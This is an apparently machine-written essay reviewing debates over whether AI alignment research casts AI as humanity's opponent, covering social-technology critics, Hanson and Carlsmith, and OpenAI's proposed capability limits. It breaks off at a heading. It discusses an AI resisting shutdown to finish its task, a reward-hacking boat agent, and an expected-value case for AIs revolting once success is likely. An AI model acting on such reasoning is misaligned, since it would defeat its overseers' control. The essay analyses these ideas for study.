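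Farrell and colleagues compare large models to markets. The price of bread reflects harvests, wages, fuel costs and the appetites of millions of people, and a shopper can act on it without knowing any of these. The price is a "lossy" summary, meaning that it leaves out most of the detail and nobody can recover that detail from it. A large model similarly summarizes what people have written, keeping many of the statistical patterns and losing the rest. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot seems to be a character because people have always used invented characters to pass on information, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

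On this view, the important questions about large models are the ones people asked about earlier technologies of the same kind, such as whether the technology will make culture more uniform and who profits when a company distributes what other people wrote. Libel law and peer review eventually followed print, and deposit insurance followed banking, because people campaigned and organised for them. Farrell and colleagues complain that technology commentators reduce such questions to "a simple battle between machines and humans".

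Two of the four authors, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, took the argument further in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They trace the error to 1990s science fiction and also describe a style of reasoning, common in debates within AI, that begins with rational agents competing against each other. Anyone who starts there has assumed a conflict before examining any real system.

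Farrell and Shalizi argue that people who want AI to replace bureaucracy hold a hopeful version of the same picture. They imagine a single system, free of emotion and bias, that carries out a leader's orders exactly. But officials must constantly choose between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, administrators of American public works had to weigh stimulating the whole economy against helping unemployed people immediately. That is a political question, and no algorithm can find the correct answer to it. Office politics would also continue under AI. If the Chinese leadership used language models to assess provincial officials, the officials could tailor their internal documents to those models.

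The argument against the enthusiasts is convincing, but the argument that large models are not agents has become less so. Farrell and colleagues list what they think intelligent agents can do: perceive a changing world and act on it, build and revise models of it, and form new goals. They grant that an artificial system could do all this in principle, since brains do, but in early 2025 they judged every existing system to be very far from it. As of late 2026, developers routinely run language models as agents that use tools, look at the results and change course. This doesn't show that the agents have goals of their own, but they can try a second approach when the first one fails, which a library catalogue can't do. Where a system's knowledge came from also doesn't settle what the system does, just as a pilot flies the plane even though nearly everything the pilot knows came from other people.

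Farrell and Shalizi also say that, although training adjusts a model to optimise a score, the finished language model does not optimise anything. They cite research in which models became more erratic ("hot messes") the longer they reasoned, and they don't expect larger models to fix this easily. If they are right, current methods are unlikely to produce a flawless schemer. But their account of institutions comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon, who held that people don't optimise either. People settle for what is good enough, yet they still have aims. An erratic agent with a harmful aim would probably be less dangerous than a steady one, but somebody would still need to stop it.

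### Bratton's two-way alignment

Bratton agrees that AI has human origins but denies that it is only a summary of culture. In *After Alignment*, his lecture for Antikythera, he says that popular AI ethics treats AI as just us, with all our biases and unequal economies, while popular writing on alignment treats it as dangerous because it is so unlike us. He asks how it can be both, though he admits that this is a "cartoon binary" and that serious researchers in both fields are subtler.

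The two views mostly don't contradict each other, because the ethicists are talking about what people are like and the alignment researchers about what people want, and these often differ. Both camps described GPT-4o's flattery correctly. The model learned it from human raters, so in that respect it was like us, but it was also misaligned, because its developers did not want it to flatter.

Bratton resolves the contradiction differently. He thinks alignment should go both ways, with AI adapting to what is wise in human culture and culture adapting to what AI reveals. He compares AI to the telescope, which people built for their own purposes and which showed them things no culture had known, including where the earth is. He says the same of climate science, which depends on supercomputer simulations of the planet. He dismisses the claim that AI is "just statistics", which he likens to calling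 a symphony just sound waves.

Farrell and colleagues argue that a large model rearranges what people put in, whereas Bratton argues that AI has already departed from human culture and is valuable for that reason. A move in the board game Go is a good test of these views. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) retells the story of "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. By AlphaGo's estimate, a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of making that move. The move came from training in which the program played against itself, not from imitating people. Although people invented Go, no summary of their games would have led to it.

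Farrell and colleagues could answer that their claim is about large models, not game-playing programs. But developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too, so one system can learn both from human text and from its own trial and error. Bratton describes such systems more accurately. Still, the two positions are closer than their language suggests, because Farrell and colleagues themselves expect large models to find patterns "invisible to any particular human".

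Bratton's next step, that culture must adapt to what AI reveals, is easier to attack. Farrell and Shalizi, writing about bureaucracy, retell a history of the Chicago grain trade that can be used against it. Nineteenth-century merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the blend only just qualified for the better grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how, because the system looked technical and neutral. Telling them that the grades revealed the truth about their grain and that they should adapt would have been bad advice.

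Large models also simplify, and they perform worst on rare cases, sometimes without any sign of it. Before a society adapts to something AI reveals, somebody has to check whether it is a discovery or a by-product of the simplification, and who gains if others accept it. Climate science passes this check because many people compare the simulations with measurements. Bratton wants AI to serve "viable planetary futures", and a critic can fairly ask who will decide what is viable.

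### An open letter and two kinds of control

Bratton raises that question himself when he discusses the campaign for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop developing the most powerful systems for six months. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. Bratton objected that there was no pause button and no "Them" to petition, though he thought the letter raised the right question, which was who is in charge.

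Other critics, who draw on Karl Marx and the political theorist Langdon Winner, accuse the letter and its supporters of three misconceptions:

- that AI acts on a will of its own
- that its development is out of control
- that better algorithms and better ethical principles can solve the problem

The critics explain the first as animism, the belief that objects are alive. In the nineteenth century Marx described factory machinery as a monster with limbs and "demonic power". Owners of early home computers talked about them as if they had intentions, and people now do the same with Siri and Alexa. The critics say people do this because it is easier to credit a device with a personality than to learn how it works.

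They argue against the second, following Winner, that some identifiable person always makes the decisions. Henry Ford deliberately made his assembly lines as fast as he could. Governments write national AI strategies and restrict chip exports. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has pushed ahead with Neom, a planned region of automated cities, at a speed that suits his own political needs. On this account, most people never had control of AI, so humanity has not lost it. The critics therefore see the remedy as political. They point to Barcelona, where residents have had some influence over an AI platform for running the city, and to San Francisco, where protests in 2022 stopped the police from deploying armed robots.

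The critics are right about the word "humanity", and many supporters of a pause would agree, since a pause was itself a political demand. The history of animism is weaker evidence, because it shows that people often see intentions in machines that have none, but not that they are wrong every time they see them.

The larger difficulty is that "control" can mean deciding whether and how fast to build a system, or being able to predict and correct what the system does. A crown prince with complete control over whether and how fast a system is built may have no ability to predict or correct what it does. The critics' own material illustrates this. They quote Winner's remark that "technology always does more than we intend", and they point out that the industrialists who built the factory towns did not intend the pollution and disease that followed. Even the people who decide how fast to build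 may not control the overall pace of development. If each of five companies speeds up because the other four have, none of them has chosen the overall pace, even though each decided deliberately to speed up.

### The second species argument

Alignment researchers have an argument for treating AI as another party, and it does not depend on animism. The researcher Richard Ngo named it the second species argument, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a version of it the gorilla problem. In the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that AIs with general human abilities would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He says the argument is far from airtight, but he finds it the quickest way to convey the worry.

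The full argument has four steps. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide, because people are better at planning, inventing and organising. If AI systems become better than people at these, the human future will depend in the same way on what the systems aim at. Developers have only rough control over those aims, as the boat race showed on a small scale. It would therefore be reckless to build such systems before anyone knows how to shape their aims reliably.

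This argument doesn't require AI systems to hate anyone or to come from outside society. People who clear a forest usually want the timber or the land and have nothing against the gorillas. Humans and gorillas also share ancestors, but that has not protected the gorillas. Critics can therefore show that AI consists of human text, labour and money without weakening any of the argument's four steps.

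The comparison is weaker in other respects. People design AI systems, choose what they learn and test them before release, while gorillas had no such control over the first humans. Members of a species also share some interests because they breed with one another and raise young, and AI systems do neither. AI systems depend on people for electricity, and humans have never depended on gorillas in a comparable way.

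The STS research on hidden labour is relevant here because AI systems need people to mine the metals, build the chips and repair the power lines, and those people can refuse, which gorillas never could. This protects people only while AI systems still need their labour, and only if enough of them notice the danger in time to refuse together. Still, AI's dependence on people is a better argument against the idea of a second species than its human origin, because dependence affects who would have power over whom.

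### Hanson and Carlsmith on fear of the other

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of this fear is prejudice. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he calls it "othering", which means treating a group with suspicion because it is different. In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, a post on his blog, he grants that distrust of the unfamiliar is often sensible, since people find it harder to predict what they don't understand. But he sees this as only a rule of thumb, and thinks it fails with descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that future AIs will be "literally our descendants" and argues that natural selection does not favour creatures that fight their own descendants for being strange.

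Hanson supports this with an economic argument. He expects many organisations to supply many AIs, under pressure from competitors and the law to keep them well behaved. When an AI misbehaves, its maker and its customers usually suffer most of the harm, so they have good reason to test it. He compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners. Such events are bad but seldom endanger the rest of the world. Where outsiders might be harmed, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

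Hanson also doubts that morality keeps people peaceful. Working adults could kill all the pensioners and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because seizing the pensioners' property might make it easier for others to seize their own later. He expects the same fears to restrain AIs, whatever their values. He thinks the main danger of a revolt would come from people who enslaved AIs because they were afraid to free them.

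Like the STS critics, Hanson rejects the picture of humans on one side and AIs on the other, but he expects AIs to own property and possibly to resent slavery. Farrell and Shalizi call this way of thinking a category error, though they too argue that AIs need not form a single camp. One of Hanson's defenders compared AIs with clever people, who might be able to defeat everyone else if they united but have never had a reason to, because cleverness does not give them the same interests. Future conflicts might just as well set some people and their AIs against other people and their AIs.

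In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear. Parents who keep their children away from a man who likes to murder people, for example, are not prejudiced. Carlsmith adds that writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of an AI takeover, fear how AIs might behave. These writers, he says, are not bothered that AIs are made of silicon and are generally willing to care about their welfare.

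Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AIs will fit into human jobs to the claim that they will have roughly human values, since an embezzler can be an excellent colleague for twenty years. He also doubts that the law would still protect people if AIs held most of the physical power. Suppose a group of AIs can either trade lawfully and gain 10 units, or revolt and gain 100 if it succeeds but lose 20 if it fails. With a 5 per cent chance of success, revolt is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 20 = −14, so the group trades. If the group becomes powerful enough to have a 50 per cent chance, revolt is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40, so it revolts, even though its values haven't changed.

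Hanson could answer that the chance of success would stay low because other AIs would defend their owners' property. He may be right, but that depends on which AIs would side with whom, and calling the fear of AI a prejudice doesn't show which side they would take.

The two also disagree about human descendants. Hanson argues that human values will go on changing even without AI, until people today would be appalled by them, much as the ancient Greeks might be appalled by the present, so he sees no reason to single out AI. Carlsmith is not sure the Greeks would be appalled if they could think the matter through. He also points out that if Hanson is right, and human values will drift until the future is worthless by present standards even on full reflection, that would be a reason to control the human future more, not to relax about AI.

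He doesn't welcome that conclusion. In his summary of the series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he calls parts of Hanson's critique implausible but says it points at "a real discomfort" about how much one generation should control the values of the next. He distinguishes altering an existing mind from arranging for one person to exist instead of another, which brainwashes nobody. He concedes that training an AI model looks less like making a new mind from nothing, so the worry about brainwashing is more serious there. At least one prominent writer on AI risk is therefore also asking what people might do to AIs, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' picture of alignment research as a defence against an enemy.

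### Conflict as a failure of design

Some alignment writing treats the absence of conflict as a rule of engineering. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, from a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, states: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." On this principle, designers who give an AI an off switch should start by asking how to build an AI that wants the switch to be there, not how to defend the switch against it. The reasoning is that designers set in motion everything that happens inside the machine, so it is all "in some sense, our fault and our choice". If the machine starts looking for ways to outwit its operators, the design has already failed, even if the machine never finds one.

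The principle is hard to follow. For example, an AI whose only aim is to deliver a parcel has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't then make the delivery. If the designers add a reward for keeping the off switch in place, the AI will leave it there but stop people from pressing it. If they give it the goal of having the switch pressed whenever people want to press it, it will gain by persuading them not to want to. If they reward it for shutting down after somebody presses the switch, it may first start another program to finish the delivery. Arbital describes the general problem as open.

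The critics charge that alignment research creates an opposition between humans and machines that does not exist. In this example, the opposition results from giving a capable machine one aim and a switch. It is not assumed at the start, and the principle is meant to remove it. The blame also falls entirely on people, as the critics would wish.

Another part of their charge does apply. Arbital's story has only two characters, the AGI and its operators, and the operators always agree with one another. But a system can be in harmony with its operators while they are in serious conflict with everyone else. If the parcel were a bomb and the operators were an army, the people at the delivery address would want to press the switch, and an AI that followed the principle perfectly would have no reason to let them.

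### Can a human-made system have aims that nobody intended?

All these writers accept that people make AI, but they disagree about whether its human origin limits the aims it can develop. The critics' charge depends on the premise that it does.

Traffic produces outcomes that no driver wants, and so do larger human institutions. Farrell and Shalizi argue that markets and bureaucracies do terrible harm even though they have nothing that could reasonably be called intentions. False statistics, for example, can cause a famine without anyone wanting one. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

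A machine can produce unintended results without having an aim, however, as one of Estrada's examples shows. The programmer Darius Kazemi built a Twitter bot that made jokes by swapping the subjects of two news headlines. Journalists had written all its material, but some of the combinations read as insults to transgender people, which Kazemi had not intended. He added a filter for slurs, explaining, "I just don't want my bots doing things that I wouldn't do myself". The bot did not try to get round the filter, because it had no aim that the filter could obstruct.

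This suggests a test for whether a system has an aim, which is to block its usual route to some result and see whether it finds another. Markets pass this test in a way. When a city caps rents, some landlords start charging new tenants for the keys. But each landlord wants the money, so the market's apparent aim is just the aim of many people in it. The boat-racing agent is different because no person was steering the boat. If its developers had moved the targets and trained it again, it would presumably have found another way to collect points. It had an aim in this modest sense, and its developers did not share it.

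A human mistake can create an aim that no human has. A critic may object that the developers chose the points, so the aim was as human as the mistake. People did make the mistake and are responsible for it, but nobody wanted the boat to go in circles. Tax loopholes are similar, except that the people who exploit them want the money.

AlphaGo won, as its designers wanted, so Move 37 was a new means to an aim they had chosen. The boat agent pursued an aim its designers had not chosen, but by simple means. Takeover researchers worry about a system that pursues an unintended aim by methods no person would have thought of. Neither example comes close to a takeover, but together they show that an unintended aim and a new method can each occur in a machine whose rules, goals and hardware all came from people.

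It is less clear that a system could acquire such an aim from culture alone. Both of these programs also learned by trial and error against a reward, which differs from absorbing what people have written. Children learn nearly everything from other people and still want things that their parents and teachers never intended, but those wants may come partly from appetites they were born with. A model trained only on text would be the clearest case. Its text would include the words of swindlers, and if it answered a request as a swindler would, its aim would have come from human culture even though no developer intended it. Experiments can show whether real models do this. The idea is not contradictory, and Farrell and colleagues do not claim that it is.

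A system can therefore be entirely human in origin and still have aims that nobody intended. The critics show that AI belongs to society, but not that it cannot oppose people, since members of society often oppose one another. Hanson gives the example of agents who manage property for owners too distant to see what they are doing. Such a manager belongs to society but can still quietly serve himself, and Hanson expects that an AI might do the same if its owners could not follow its work.

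The same comparison counts against dividing humans and machines into two camps. When a manager steals, the owners call in an auditor, who may well be another firm's manager, rather than conclude that managers as a class are against them. If an AI system turned out to have an aim of its own, the people it threatened might likewise need other AI systems to detect that aim, and any people making money from the system might try to keep it running.

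## Evidence from texts and fieldwork: how alignment researchers write and work

The critics start from the claim that alignment researchers write as if one AI faced one humanity. Several teams have checked this by reading what the researchers publish. They have learned a good deal about how the field uses "human values" but much less about how it uses "AI".

### What 94 papers mean by "values"

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment to find out what alignment researchers take human values to be. The team, which includes staff from Google and Google DeepMind, began with four highly cited papers about training models on human preferences, including the InstructGPT paper. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, sorted them by number of citations and dropped those that mentioned value alignment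 only in passing. Two members of the team then read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it.

They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 91 per cent named no particular group whose values a system should follow, and 82 per cent used preferences in place of values. Only 3 per cent gave a "thick" description, which places a value in the lives of the people who hold it, as Geertz did with the Balinese bets.

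The 91 per cent is the critics' best figure, because a paper that mentions human values without saying whose gives the impression that humanity is undivided. But some researchers leave the question out on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote Leike and colleagues, who in 2018 called their method "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", meaning that it would work with any values if people supplied enough feedback. They also quote Burns and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that there was "No need to solve human values" before making a model safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Both groups assume that engineers can build the method first and somebody can choose the values later, a thesis Gabriel doubts, but neither assumes that people agree.

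Deciding whether a paper defines values takes judgement, and the annotators often disagreed. Pairs of them agreed on this question about 75 per cent of the time, but two people who each said "no" to a random 79 per cent of papers would agree 67 per cent of the time by chance (0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.22. It was 0.30 for whether a paper says whose values it means, and 0.13 for whether a paper treats values as fixed, where pairs agreed about half the time. The team talked through many of the disagreements, but not all. Most of the papers probably do leave values undefined, but with agreement this low, the difference between 79 per cent and, say, 65 per cent means little.

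The choice of starting papers matters more. Researchers who cite work on preference learning tend to use preferences too, so the 82 per cent figure applies to that branch of alignment research and may not hold for the rest. A review that started from papers on AI takeover would probably have found less about preferences, and might have found even less about whose values count.

Smart and colleagues also describe a trend they call "alignment without humans". Some researchers have replaced human raters with language models, arguing that people are expensive, slow and unreliable about their own preferences. A few simulate the people too. The review gives examples of this but no count, and its figures on human raters contradict each other. It reports that 29 of the 94 papers gave the size of their rater pool, but also that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. If both were true,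 about 126 papers would have used human raters, more than the whole sample.

When one model grades another, human judgement still shapes the result, even though no person judges the AI directly at that step and it is harder to tell whose judgement is involved. The grading model learned what to approve of from text and ratings that people had produced earlier, and somebody chose that model as the grader.

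None of the 13 questions covers whether a paper deals with one AI system or several, so the review tests the critics' claim about humanity but not their claim about AI. Alignment researchers do study groups of interacting systems, and counting how much safety research does this would test the claim about AI directly.

### Two-way alignment and three targets

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers from machine learning, language processing and the study of how people use computers. Most were published between January 2019 and January 2024. The review followed PRISMA, a standard set of guidelines for systematic reviews. They observe that many of the papers discuss humans in general without specifying a group, which agrees with the 91 per cent that Smart and colleagues found in a narrower selection of papers.

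Shen and colleagues complain that alignment researchers often treat alignment as static and one-way, with engineers adjusting AI to people who stay as they are. This complaint prompted their review, so it is better read as a premise than a result. They propose adding a second direction, "aligning humans to AI", which covers helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. They also found that researchers often overlook some values, including loyalty and environmental protection.

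Adding a second direction makes the relationship more realistic but still leaves only two parties. The framework has "Humans" at one end and "AI" at the other, and its humans include both people who use AI and people who never use it but are affected by it. An employer who buys a program to sort job applications is therefore on the same side as the applicants the program rejects. Under the framework, applicants who rewrite their CVs to suit the program are humans adapting to AI, but it would be at least as accurate to say they are adapting to the employer.

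The position paper by Jha and colleagues is more useful on this point because it identifies, for each of its three meanings of "alignment", what researchers are trying to align and to what. In work on reliability, researchers align a model's measurable behaviour to its developers' intentions. In work on social effects, they align deployed systems, in realistic settings, to some outside moral standard. In work on takeover, they align whatever a future system optimises for to any target that does not involve taking over.

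None of these three targets is simply the values of humanity. Developers are a small, identifiable group, and the outside standard could be one community's. The takeover researchers mostly want to avoid one outcome, and a great many different societies would count as having avoided it. Yet Jha and colleagues also quote alignment papers that define the goal, in passing, as acting in accordance with "human values". Papers may often use that phrase in the introduction while their experiments aim at something narrower. Jha and colleagues reached their three meanings by argument and did not draw a sample, so they cannot say how often this happens.

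Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, agree with the critics that the word "alignment" suggests "two well-defined things being made equal or flush". But most of their essay is about the supposed divide between "AI ethics" and "alignment". They describe these camps as stereotypes, and say that the two groups overlap, disagree internally and leave many people out. Their analysis makes it risky to generalize about how "the field" writes, and critics who object to treating AI as one thing should be equally careful not to treat alignment researchers as one group.

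### How public figures talk about AI

The charge fits public statements better than papers. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues closely read 31 English-language texts, most from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They chose texts by prominent computer scientists, investors, economists and journalists that others in the debate had cited or reported. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI, 10 as "catastrophist", 5 as critical of both camps and 3 as mixed.

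Both enthusiasts and catastrophists addressed humanity as a whole. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI would "save the world", while the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, called for a global effort against the risk of extinction. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that this abstract "humanity" hides who gains and who loses. For example, people in poorer countries do most of the menial work behind AI models, while most of the profit goes to rich countries. Treating everyone as if they were in the same position makes it harder for the people who are worse off to organise.

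Many of the texts also presented AI as acting and people as reacting, which makes human and machine agency look like opposites. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli on a sexist AI system that rejects a woman's job application. The woman is in the power of the program, but also of the people who wrote it and those who decided to use it.

This is close to what the critics allege, but the 31 texts are not alignment papers. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also acknowledge that short pieces for a general audience leave out nuance. Some of their technical criticism is out of date. They took GPT-4's poor results on programming problems newer than its training data as a sign that models generalise badly, but models have since solved open problems in mathematics. Their account of how people talk about AI does not depend on that point.

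Friederich and Dung, in *Mind & Language*, criticise the common suggestion that somebody should "solve the alignment problem" before building highly capable AI agents. They call this the "Manhattan project framing", after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. People who use this framing often assume that a system is either aligned or not, that alignment is a natural kind (a category that exists regardless of how people classify things), and that achieving it is mainly a scientific and technical job. They may also assume that the job is feasible and that researchers can clearly tell when it is done.

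All of this was roughly true of the bomb. It would either explode or not, and once it exploded the physicists knew they had succeeded. If alignment is similar, a government can reasonably wait for an announcement that it has been solved and then let companies build as fast as they like. But if alignment comes in degrees, depends on whose intentions count and needs upkeep after release, nobody will ever be able to properly make that announcement. Friederich and Dung argue that the framing may therefore push societies to develop AI faster than is responsible, though an analysis of the framing cannot show whether it does.

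### A limit on AI "relative to people"

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence here means AI much more capable than people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before exceeding each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

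Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress towards a limit with perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. Suppose a text has N word fragments and the model gives probability p_i to the fragment that actually appears at position i. The model's loss is then L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i, and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

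OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, so they should track improvements in prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on internal code that it keeps out of training fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

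The wording of the proposal suggests a single scale with people at one point on it. An IQ is one number. In an accompanying statement, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman wrote of "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and a limit set that way seems to need a number for people as well. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found the same assumption, that intelligence is something to measure and compare across humans and machines, in the earlier texts they studied.

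The mechanism is different, because perplexity is not a useful way to rank people alongside models. A programmer who had to guess the next fragment of somebody else's code thousands of times would presumably do worse than many models that could not do the programmer's job. The proposal also doesn't need a human score. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor what models do had reached a particular milestone. The plan compares what models can do with what human overseers can follow, using whatever tools they have.

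Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures:

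| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different scores, and GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Even these four models from one company cannot be ranked on a single scale of "smarter", so all of humanity is unlikely to have one place on it.

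Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some support for this worry. Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

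Neither company imagines a single AI. Altman and Brockman write for rival companies and want shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. But their limit would apply to one model at a time, so a company could keep a model just below the limit and run a million copies of it together without changing its perplexity. Kaplan wants several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last covers a whole laboratory, including its staff, chips and agents, and is already close to an infrastructural measure.

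Critics of the word "humanity" will object more to what the proposal leaves open. It says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but not where the first limit should be or, as Constantin notes, who would check that companies obeyed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Under the proposal as written, the "people" who remain in control could be voters, governments or the managements of a few companies.

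### What people in AI say when somebody asks them

Interviews can capture views that researchers leave out of their published work, but the interviewer's questions may introduce the very assumption being tested. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked AI safety experts whether there would be a "human-level AI", defined as a system that could do practically all economically valuable thinking more cheaply than a person, and what the first one would probably look like. The question presupposes a single system and a single human level, much as the critics would predict.

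The answers were less uniform. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a summary of the 17 interviews, reports that many of the experts saw takeover by a misaligned AI as the main threat, but that more of them opposed the standard views than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen people are too few to estimate how common each view is, but their answers show that experts who accept a question about "the first human-level AI" can still disagree about what would follow.

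How a standard view forms in the first place is the subject of Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is a community's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues trace how effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the idea of existential risk and AI safety drew several groups into one such community. They describe four ways in which its ideas develop and spread:

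- online community-building, through career advice and web forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

In their view, the community's proposals have converged on "a narrow set of technical solutions" and do not engage with work from outside it. A newcomer might get career advice from people in the community, read its forecasts and then enter a competition judged by other members. Each step rewards familiarity with how the community frames the problem. In journalism, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly describes how researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, perhaps losing some of academia's strengths.

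This would explain how a phrase such as "the alignment problem" could spread without much challenge, but it does not establish that the phrase misled anyone. Most scientific fields train newcomers to frame problems in a particular way. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the AI safety community and did not examine similar communities in depth, so their work cannot show whether that community is narrower than, say, researchers who study bias in algorithms. Shazeda Ahmed also worked on the review of 94 papers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

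An older interview study, *Good systems, bad data?* (Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to the alternative that the critics favour. It reports on 26 interviews with people whose work involved AI: 8 in technology, 10 in policy and 8 in law. The researchers interviewed the technologists first and used what they learned to choose six applications to ask the others about, including bank loans, organ transplant lists and criminal sentencing. They then coded the interviews and looked for recurring themes.

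One theme was that the interviewees blamed failures on data. "The data is what you got," said one technologist, who added that biased data would give a biased result. This made the algorithm and the design of the system seem blameless. Another interviewee, who held a senior post at a technology company, said that because the company sold computers, data from its own website might come mainly from technical enthusiasts. The team might then decide that the bias did not matter in this application. Blaming "bad data" treats the bias as a property of the data, when people chose the website as a source and would decide whether to accept the result.

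In response, Slota and colleagues propose an infrastructural view. They suggest treating any AI application as the most visible part of an "inter-network" of data sources, standards, organisations and other applications, and looking for the causes of failure throughout it. The interviews partly support this proposal, since they show that the usual explanation leaves people out. They don't show that an infrastructural explanation leads to better repairs, which would require comparing what happened to systems after each kind of diagnosis.

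The study also predates ChatGPT, and its interviewees were not alignment researchers. They distinguished the algorithm from the data, not humans from AI. But when asked about bad consequences, many interviewees brought up HAL and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. They were familiar with the image of AI as a single enemy, though they had not learned it from alignment papers.

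A few people inside the industry do see humans and AI as two sides, and they favor the AI. The journalist Jasmine Sun has attended the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI circles and interviewed people off the record. In an account by Qureshi, she recalls a man whose worry about the future was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" By monkeys he meant humans, and he thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more. Sun does not think this belief is common in the AI laboratories, but it shows that people can see humans and AI as two sides without fearing the AI.

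None of these studies follows an alignment team through its daily work, which is where fieldwork could add most to a reading of papers. Ahmed's conference talk, *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, was due to draw on new fieldwork about the utopias and dystopias that AI engineers in the United States imagine, but what engineers imagine is again different from what they do. An observer inside a team could watch what happens when two raters disagree, who rewrites the instructions for the next batch, and whether anyone talks about humanity or only about customer complaints.

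## Evidence from experiments: what the framing does to people and to models

Experimenters have mostly tested the effects of describing AI as a single opponent by varying something close to that description, such as how dangerous or how human AI sounds. They have also varied the text that language models learn from, and some of those effects are much larger.

### Extinction stories and present harms

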